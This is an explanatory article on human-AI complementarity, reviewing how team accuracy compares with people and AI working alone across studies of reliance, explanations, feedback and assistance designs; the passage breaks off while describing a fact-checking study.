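# Complementarity in human-AI decision making, and why one fixed form of AI assistance often falls short

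## What complementarity means and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system helps a person, who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to plan care for patients who are likely to return to hospital, and judges use them when deciding on bail. Much of the research uses simpler tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. For one review, the AI recommended "positive" with a confidence of 62.7%, its own estimate of the chance that it was right. The screen highlighted the most positive sentence in the review and, because the confidence was low, the most negative one too. The recommendation was wrong, so anyone who followed it made a mistake they might have avoided alone. On other reviews, the AI was right and an unaided reader might have been wrong.

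Complementarity is the result that designers of such systems hope for: a person and an AI that together are more accurate than either is alone. Measuring it takes three numbers. The person's accuracy is the share of cases that people get right without help. The AI's accuracy is the share in which its own answer is right. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when the person decides with the AI's help. ("Team" is the usual word in the literature, though the AI's part may be a single line of text on a screen.)

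A team meets the lower standard if it beats the unassisted person. It meets the higher standard, which is complementarity, if it beats whichever of the two is better:

team accuracy > max(person's accuracy, AI's accuracy)

Bansal and colleagues put the idea into this form, arguing that a developer who cares about accuracy has no reason to deploy a team that does worse than one of its members. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) trace the field's interest in the concept to Bansal and colleagues' paper and note that some researchers call the same thing synergy. They also doubt that relative accuracy can serve as the goal by itself.

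Real teams have met both standards, only the lower one, or neither. In an income-prediction experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone were right 65% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the team 73%. The team met the lower standard, but the AI alone was more accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' own study of beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84% and the team 89%, which is complementarity. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with advice that was wrong half the time by design. In the group that saw recommendations without explanations, accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. This missed even the lower standard, though the drop was not statistically significant.

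It helps to check which comparison a paper makes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "complementarity" for any team that beats the AI alone. An expert with a weak AI could meet that definition even if the expert would have done better alone.

### A worked example

Take 100 yes-or-no cases. The person answers all of them alone, the AI does the same, and the results look like this:

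| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The person scores 70 and the AI 80. Someone who always chose the better of their two answers would score 90.

Now let the person decide with the AI's help, and suppose that the final decision is always one of the two original answers. Where the two agree there is nothing to choose, so the team keeps the 60 shared successes and the 10 shared failures. The other 30 cases settle the result. Let q be the share of the 20 AI-only-right cases in which the person follows the AI, and r the share of the 10 person-only-right cases in which the person holds firm. Then:

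team score = 60 + 20q + 10r

Someone with q = 0.6 and r = 0.9 scores 60 + 12 + 9 = 81, which barely achieves complementarity because it is one more than the AI scores alone. Someone more willing to follow the AI, with q = 0.8 and r = 0.4, scores 60 + 16 + 4 = 80. This is ten more than they would score alone, but the same as the AI alone. Someone with q and r both at 0.3 sides with the wrong answer in most disagreements and scores 60 + 6 + 3 = 69, which is below their own unassisted score.

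The team meets the lower standard, beating the person alone, when 20q > 10(1 − r), because the person gains 20q cases by accepting corrections and loses 10(1 − r) by giving up right answers. The team beats the AI when 10r > 20(1 − q), because it gains the 10r cases in which the person keeps a right answer and loses the 20(1 − q) in which the person rejects a correct recommendation. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that the general forms of these two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for complementarity, as long as the final decision never departs from an answer on which person and AI agree. When the AI is more accurate than the person, as here, only the condition for beating the AI matters, because a team that scores above 80 is already above 70.

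This condition is hard to meet. Even someone who never gives up a right answer (r = 1) has to accept more than half of the AI's corrections to outscore it. Willingness to follow the AI does not help much by itself. If a person cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the AI with the same probability f in any disagreement, then q = f and r = 1 − f, and the expected score is 70 + 10f, which is at most 80, the AI's own score. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise prove that, in yes-or-no decisions with an AI that does better than chance, a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones cannot be expected to beat the AI, however many they accept. For the same reason, the rate of agreement with the AI is a poor guide to the final score. In their example, the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations, but the final score can be anywhere from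 4 to 10.

The assumption that the team ends with one of the two answers is fairly safe in yes-or-no tasks, where it fails only if the team rejects an answer that both share. With more options, the team can reach a correct answer that neither had given. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumor and an AI that finds no tumor. If the radiologist learns which region of the scan drove the AI's answer and combines that with the patient's history, the two may arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign tumor. Hemmer and colleagues count such gains separately from gains that come from choosing well between two existing answers. In their made-up set of 25 cases, the AI errs 13 times, the person 15 times and the team 9 times. The team makes four fewer errors than the AI. Three of those four come from taking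 the person's right answer. The fourth is a net gain, because the team solves three cases that neither could solve alone but gets two wrong that the AI had right.

It is debatable whether a team should count as complementary just for choosing well between its members' answers. The standard definition compares the team with the better of its two members, but Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a much stricter benchmark, the perfect chooser. A team that only picks between the two answers can equal this benchmark but never beat it. The team with 81 would therefore fall nine cases short, and even perfect choices would not let it pass.

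### Where the room for improvement comes from

The perfect chooser's score of 90 depends on how often the person and the AI fail in different cases, which their separate accuracies do not determine. If the person still scores 70 and the AI 80, but the AI is right whenever the person is, then both are right in 70 cases, only the AI in 10, and neither in 20. The perfect chooser now scores 80, the same as the AI alone, so complementarity is impossible for any team that picks between the two answers. If instead both are right in 50 cases, only the AI in 30, and only the person in 20, the perfect chooser scores 100.

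*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows with proofs and data that accuracy does not guarantee complementarity, which also depends on how correlated the person's errors are with the AI's. On a range of real forecasting questions, current models did not meet the required conditions by default, and prompting them to err differently from people helped little. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI can be too weak to help, because people misuse its advice, or so strong that it does better without the person. Complementarity occurs between these two thresholds, which move closer together as the person's information and the AI's overlap more. With little overlap, even a weak AI can help.

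Hemmer and colleagues name two sources of useful differences between a person and an AI. First, they may have different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an AI may have only the X-ray image. Second, they may have different abilities, even with the same information. An AI can pick up small variations in data that people miss, and people can manage a new kind of task after a few attempts, while an AI may need a lot of training data.

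They tested each source in an experiment. In the first, participants estimated house prices, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final figure. Because the answers were numbers, the experiment measured average error instead of accuracy. The AI used the address, the size and the number of rooms, and was off by $163,080 on average. Participants with the same information were off by $251,282 alone and $160,095 with the AI's help, which was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's error. Other participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Their average error was $200,510 alone, worse than the AI's, but $148,009 with its help, clearly better than the AI's.

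The second experiment varied ability. Participants classified distorted images with one of two AIs. One had ordinary training, and the researchers trained the other, the complementary AI, to do well on images that people find hard. For the test, they picked 15 images on which the two AIs had the same error rate, about 27%. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time, teams with the ordinary AI 24.7%, and teams with the complementary AI 14.6%. The size of this gain is specific to those 15 images. On the full set of test images, the complementary AI was less accurate, with an error rate of 33.75% against 26.66% for the ordinary AI. The direction of the gain is consistent with the fact that when an AI is right where people are wrong, teams can avoid more errors by choosing well between the two answers.

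### Overreliance and underreliance

Differences between the person and the AI only create an opportunity, and q and r measure how much of it people use. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Underreliance means not following it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. In the 100 cases, 1 − q is the rate of underreliance, and 1 − r is the rate of harmful overreliance, in which the person swaps a right answer for a wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues introduced these measures as relative AI reliance (q) and relative self-reliance (r). Their participants who saw recommendations without explanations had a q of about 0.30 and an r of about 0.72, which means they rejected most of the good advice and most of the bad advice.

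Many papers measure overreliance more broadly, as the share of all cases with a wrong AI answer in which the final decision is also wrong, including those that the person would have got wrong anyway. Consider again the person with q = 0.6 and r = 0.9, who achieves complementarity. The AI is wrong in 20 cases. This person gives up a right answer in one of them, and had the same wrong answer as the AI from the start in ten others. Overreliance is therefore 11 out of 20, or 55%, by the broad count, but only 1 out of 10 by the narrow count. A similarly broad count makes underreliance look smaller. The eight corrections that this person turns down are 40% of the 20 they needed, but only 10% of the 80 cases in which the AI is right. The same decisions can therefore suggest too much reliance on the AI or too little, depending on the denominator.

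Both counts are widely used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broad count and ten used the narrow one. Schemmer and colleagues object that the broad count cannot distinguish a person whom the AI misled from a person whose own mistake happened to match the AI's. The narrow count, however, requires researchers to know what the person would have answered without the advice.

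Campagner and colleagues gathered seven sets of clinical decisions in which the clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The values of q and r below follow from the published counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | q | r | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.91 | No |
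| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.86 | No |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.85 | No |
| Small-bowel lesions on endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.85 | No |
| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.90 | Yes |

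All seven teams met the lower standard, but only the three whose clinicians were more accurate than the AI met the higher one. The other four, in which the AI was more accurate, fell short because the clinicians relied on it too little. In the small-bowel study, the clinicians rejected 350 correct recommendations, and the team got 21 fewer of the 4,480 decisions right than the AI did. Campagner and colleagues call the shortfall with a more accurate AI a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians in these four teams kept their answer in 85% to 91% of the cases in which they alone were right.

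In the X-ray study, the final answer was not always one of the two that the clinician and the AI had first given. In 26 of the 288 decisions, the clinician and the AI agreed at first, but the clinician then switched to a different answer. The abandoned answer was usually right. The team still did well because q and r were both high.

### The forms that help can take

In all seven clinical studies, the person answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise. 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design, called recommendation after, because it records the first answer needed to calculate q and r. Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks. People may anchor on their first answer, which would lower q and could explain some of the stubbornness in the clinical figures. Many real decisions also have no step where the person commits to an answer before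 seeing the AI's.

The alternative is recommendation first, in which the person sees the AI's answer before deciding. This is closer to how many working systems operate, but it doesn't record what the person would have answered alone. Researchers can still easily compare the team's accuracy with that of a group that works without help, but to measure q and r they have to estimate the missing answers.

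Other forms of assistance withhold the recommendation. With explanation only, the AI gives relevant reasons and the person draws the conclusion. With evidence only, it supplies relevant material, such as a passage from a document or a region of a scan, and the person must also interpret it. Ferrario and colleagues argue that the definition of complementarity still covers an AI that only supplies information, provided the AI could in principle produce its own answer to compare with the team's. Help can also be given on demand or not at all. Giving no help provides the baseline for the lower standard, and may also be the best choice when the AI is likely to mislead.

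Assistance is fixed if every person gets the same form of help on every case, and adaptive if its form, timing or presence changes with the person, the case or both. The book-review screen was slightly adaptive, because the AI's confidence determined whether the screen highlighted the most negative sentence as well as the most positive one.

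## What happens when everyone gets the same assistance

Most of the evidence on complementarity comes from experiments with fixed assistance or something close to it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, so each result can be judged by both standards. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

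The experiments measured performance differently, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores across participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review study, the standard deviations were 9 points for people alone and 5 for people with the AI's help, so the seven-point gain in accuracy gives a g of about 1.

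Human-AI teams with fixed assistance usually did better than the unassisted person, with an average g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). On average, they did worse than the better of person and AI, with a g of -0.23 (-0.39 to -0.07). However, counting differences of any size, teams beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 results on decision tasks scored by accuracy and did worse in the other 175. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favor of teams that beat the unassisted person. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

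### Which tasks, and who is stronger

Two features of the experiments made a large difference to the results:

| Results | Number | g against the better of person and AI | g against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | -0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | -0.53 | 0.73 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

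(The figures for who was stronger come from a separate model for each group. The paper's main analysis gives -0.54 and 0.46 against the better of the two.)

In a decision task, the person picks from a set of options or gives a number, while in a creation task the answer is open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the study, gives diagnosing medical cases as an example of the first and generating new images as an example of the second. The gain on creation tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it did differ significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation mixes work that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can take over. But in one of their experiments, people who edited summaries drafted by an AI scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI alone (4.7) but worse than people writing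 alone (5.8).

The second feature, whether people or the AI performed better alone, mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

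That may be true, but the pattern could appear without it. A person much like the clinicians in the ECG study might accept 40% of the AI's corrections (q = 0.4) and keep 85% of their own right answers (r = 0.85). In the worked example, where the person scores 70 alone and the AI 80, the team would then score 60 + 8 + 8.5 = 76.5, which is below the AI. If the person scored 80 and the AI 70, the same q and r would give the team 60 + 4 + 17 = 81, which is above both and therefore complementarity. The team does better in the second case because the person still favors their own answers, which are now right more often than the AI's.

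Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, two features that designers have worked on a great deal, made no significant difference. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the effect size (g) for the two together was -0.25 with explanations and -0.21 without them.

### Newer systems

The AI systems in these experiments are now old. Just over half of the results came from deep-learning models, and the rest from simpler models or a simulated AI. Results showed some sign of improvement over the period. The average for the human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from -0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to -0.47 in 2021 and close to zero in 2022 and 2023.

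The improvement did not carry over to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with AI agents that search for papers, screen them and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons between human-AI teams and unassisted people from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. On average, the teams did better than the unassisted people (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI (g = -0.35, 95% interval -0.52 to -0.18). Without outlying experiments, the average was -0.20, still clearly negative. Teams beat the unassisted person by a wide margin only where the AI alone outperformed the person.

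Even these experiments tested models that lag behind the current best, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. Better models would not necessarily produce better human-AI teams. As AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks, and on such tasks teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

### How the same advice helps and harms

Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows the behavior behind such averages in more detail. They began by noting that several earlier studies had found people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations, but that in every one the AI alone outperformed the team. In one study of deceptive reviews, for example, people alone scored 51%, the team 75% and the AI 87%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, they may have few chances to correct it, and copying it is a good strategy.

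Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people had been in pilot studies. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 beer reviews, 84% of the 50 book reviews, and 65% of the 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. This made complementarity more likely than it is in most settings.

About 100 crowd workers took part in each condition. Some worked alone. The others first saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlights on the reviews and short written arguments on the logic questions. One version of the explanations covered only the AI's preferred answer, another covered its top two, and an adaptive version switched between them according to the AI's confidence. Participants found out after each question whether they had been right. On the reviews,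 they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

Every team condition achieved complementarity, but no explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Explanations prepared by a researcher did no better than the AI's own. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

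The adaptive version made people more skeptical of low-confidence recommendations but did not make the team more accurate. In each set of reviews, the low-confidence half contained seven of the AI's eight errors and 18 correct answers. All 25 carried a warning, so people could not use it to identify which seven to reject.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed the data, pooling all the conditions with AI help. The last two columns compare the team with unassisted people, in percentage points:

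| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | -10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | -13.2 |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | -14.2 |

The AI was wrong on 23 questions in total, and on each of them the teams did worse than people working alone. The teams still did better overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. On beer reviews, they gained 11.3 points on the 84% of questions the AI got right and lost 13.2 points on the 16% it got wrong, a net gain of about 7.4 points.

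This also indicates when fixed assistance would miss the lower standard. If people had responded the same way to a worse AI, the beer-review teams would have done worse than unassisted people once the AI was wrong on about 46% of reviews. For book reviews, where people needed less help, the threshold is about 37%. In practice, people might notice the errors and follow the AI less. Still, in Schemmer and colleagues' study, where the AI was wrong half the time, participants did not improve with its advice.

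The main finding, that teams beat both people and AI, is less secure for the 20 logic questions than for the reviews. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the finding held for both kinds of review but not for the logic questions.

The losses may also be specific to one-way advice. In Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset, 667 people answered questions alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. They improved even on questions that the model usually got wrong by itself. However, a model can answer differently in conversation than in a test, so some of these gains may still have come from people adopting a correct answer from the model.

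### A fixed design that worked

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success on a decision task. In a classroom game, 69 participants decided how many units of a single product to order in each period. They earned money from sales and paid to store unsold stock. The assistance followed a fixed sequence. A standard inventory algorithm calculated an order, a language model reviewed the calculation and could change the order, and the player saw both recommendations and the model's reasoning before deciding.

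Scores were profits as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over. Across three scenarios, players who had both the algorithm and the language model averaged 0.534. The algorithm and language model without a player averaged 0.482, and players who saw only the algorithm's recommendation averaged 0.466. The better of these two baselines in each scenario averaged 0.484, and players with both forms of help scored about 10% higher than that (one-sided p = .0001).

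Players seem to have helped by noticing things that the model missed. In one scenario, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes accepted the resulting recommendation, while players ordered more. The sequence of steps may matter too. When the model placed the orders and players could only offer guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464, no better than the model alone.

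The "person alone" in this comparison had the algorithm's help, and no one played unassisted. The experiment therefore shows that a language model and an algorithm-assisted person can do better together than either does separately. The usual definition of complementarity requires the score of an unassisted person, which the experiment did not measure.

A higher average also doesn't mean that each player did better than both they and the AI would have done alone. Suppose one player would score 40 alone, another 80, and the AI 60, so the players and the AI both average 60. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 60 and 80. Their average of 70 beats both baselines, but the weaker player only matched the AI, and the stronger one only matched their own solo score.

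Baek and colleagues could not directly measure how many players gained from working with the language model, because nobody played the same scenario both with and without it. Instead, they compared the spread of scores between players who had the model and players who didn't. Suppose 80% of people would score at most 50 using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 20% score at most 50 when working with the AI. Then at least 60% must have gained from working with it. By this method, at least 60% of players gained in the swimwear scenario, 30% in the blazer scenario and 36% in the trousers scenario. These minimums have wide margins of error, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81% for the swimwear scenario.

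The average gain per player, measured against the better of that player's own score and the AI's, was clearly positive only for swimwear, at 0.048. It was 0.022 for trousers and -0.012 for blazers, and neither was distinguishable from zero. If the blazer estimates are right, at least 30% of players gained while the average player lost slightly, so some others must have done worse than if they had relied on the better of themselves and the AI.

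### Gains for some, losses for others

Similar differences appear throughout the research. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results compare people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. They estimate that about 98% of the variation in these results is not due to sampling error. Task type and the relative strength of the person and the AI explain some of it, but much remains unexplained.

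People also respond differently to the same assistance. One participant in Bansal and colleagues' study first judged the beer reviews independently, got several wrong, and then followed the AI every time. Another, working on book reviews, tried following the AI and stopped after two wrong answers. Riedl and Weidmann found that on the logic questions, participants varied nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their overall accuracy. Those who deferred more did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues' participants each worked under only one condition, so the data cannot show whether the people the AI misled would have done better with a different kind of help.

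## The view that one well-chosen design is enough

Fixed assistance may have performed poorly on average simply because most of the designs were poor. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people typically received a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation or a confidence score, and had to work out for themselves when to trust it. We can learn little about the best design from an average over designs like these. In Baek and colleagues' inventory game, a fixed sequence of steps raised profits above both baselines, which suggests that good designs exist. On this view, designers need to find one good design and give it to everyone.

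A single design has practical advantages too. It is cheaper to build and maintain than a system that keeps changing, and easier to explain. It is also fairer in one sense, because two clerks with the same file see the same screen, and neither gets less help because software has classified them as a certain type. Testing is much easier as well. Comparing five designs takes five groups of people. If a system instead picks one of the five for each of two types of person at each of three levels of model confidence, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible rules, too many for any experiment to compare.

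The design does have to be well chosen, and showing more information is often not enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who saw only an overall recommendation followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases. People who also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of data the AI had used did so in 66.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed would have scored 75%. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding an analysis written by a language model to the AI's predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, whether people saw the analysis all at once or in sequence.

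### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and push people to reason instead. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that AI explanations need something similar. In their account, people rarely study each explanation and instead follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is, so a better explanation does little until something makes them engage with it.

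The study tested three forcing designs. In the first, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the second (recommendation after), they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said the AI was processing the image. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another condition had no AI.

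The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for that first step:

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
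| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have done without its help. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, people scored 33% with forcing and 35% with the simple designs, and the difference was not significant. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages in the table imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more bad advice, but apparently more good advice too. Both kinds of design met the lower standard but fell far short of the AI's 75%.

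People also found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist such systems. Designers cannot solve this just by adding more friction, because too much can increase mental load and reduce performance (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

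The benefits were also uneven, which complicates the argument from fairness. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change, although both groups got better at finding the ingredient. Giving everyone the same screen can therefore widen the gap between the two groups. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing for the few cases where it would help most, which would make the assistance adaptive.

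### Giving people the chance to learn

Another explanation for past failures is that experimenters gave people no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. If people can learn this, the assistance can stay fixed while its users adapt. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a reanalysis first posted in December 2025. For each of the 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, they recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after deciding (outcome feedback). The typical experiment had one session, about 30 questions, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

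| Results | Number | g against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | -0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | -0.17 | -0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | -0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | -0.31 | -0.48 to -0.11 |

Feedback made an estimated difference of 0.34 overall (-0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 among results with explanations (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, it made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible, because people who never learn which recommendations were wrong cannot learn to recognize a bad explanation.

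The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. The intervals for both averages with feedback include zero, so they do not establish complementarity. None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, Bansal and colleagues' study provided feedback, but its people and AI were also evenly matched, which favors complementarity with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of Vaccaro and colleagues' other explanatory factors alongside feedback, and the direction of the results held in all 12 versions. They still describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments.

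Two experiments outside that collection did assign feedback at random. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports one in which 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Some also received explanations, feedback or both. Feedback increased people's trust in the AI more reliably than explanations did, but it improved their accuracy only modestly. Some people moved their predictions past the AI's figure, and others moved away from it. People who had followed the AI on one couple and found that their own first guess was better tended to trust it much less on later ones. Participants had only ten scored predictions to learn from, so the experiment is weak evidence of what months of feedback would do.

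In the other experiment, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with a language model. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for a wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, it persuaded 67% of those whose model had been reliable and 21% of those whose model had been unreliable. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

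Feedback therefore taught people how much to trust the assistant in general, but not how to recognize a particular wrong answer. Without feedback, they learned almost nothing. Students with a reliable assistant gave up a right answer more often with feedback than without it (67% against 38%). The test was hard, because after four correct answers, students had good reason to trust the fifth. But complementarity depends on telling good advice from bad, so general trust is not enough.

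Quick feedback may also be hard to provide outside an experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice can take a long time to appear and depend on many other factors, and that some questions are never settled.

### Making advice easy to check

The best recent evidence for a single design comes from a system that makes its recommendations quick to verify. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the company that sued them, but it must first check that the company's paperwork is in order. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for this work. A language model extracts relevant quotes and tables from the filings, and software confirms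 that they appear there. The model then marks whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the passages that support its answer.

The experiment randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Across the paper's results for seven requirements, accuracy averaged about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students with the AI. Students with the AI scored higher than both on six of the seven. In checking the evidence for a debtor's address, for example, unaided students were right 85% of the time, the AI 89% and students with the AI 92%. Their margin over the AI was not statistically significant, so the study is firm evidence only that students did better with the AI than without it. Even so, the AI alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement,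 and in such cases teams have usually done much worse than the AI.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that such assistants are most promising where a person can check an answer faster than they can find it. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. With a citation, the person can check one passage instead. A citation helps less when the hard part is deciding what the passage means.

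A more restrictive design removes the need to judge the AI's advice at all. In Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. The AI scored every available move from 0 to 1, and players could choose only from moves that it rated nearly as good as its favorite:

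allowed if score ≥ best score − ε

The system also gives every move except the best a small random boost. The player can make any move when ε is 1, but is limited almost entirely to the AI's first choice when ε is 0. An algorithm searches between these values for the one that gives the highest average score. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI, even though the AI alone was far better than unaided players.

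Here, one rule for everyone achieves complementarity, though the menu it produces changes with the situation. The rule works because it stops the player from choosing moves that the AI rates as very poor. But it also blocks good moves that the AI has wrongly rated as very poor. That may be acceptable in a game, but a doctor or a judge would need some way to override the restriction.

### What a fact-checker should see

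The most detailed search for a good design is a Google DeepMind project on fact-checking, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It aimed to improve human supervision of AI. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users, was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The participants were online workers without special training in the task.

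The AI was a version of Gemini trained to check facts. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence, the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, was fairly well calibrated.

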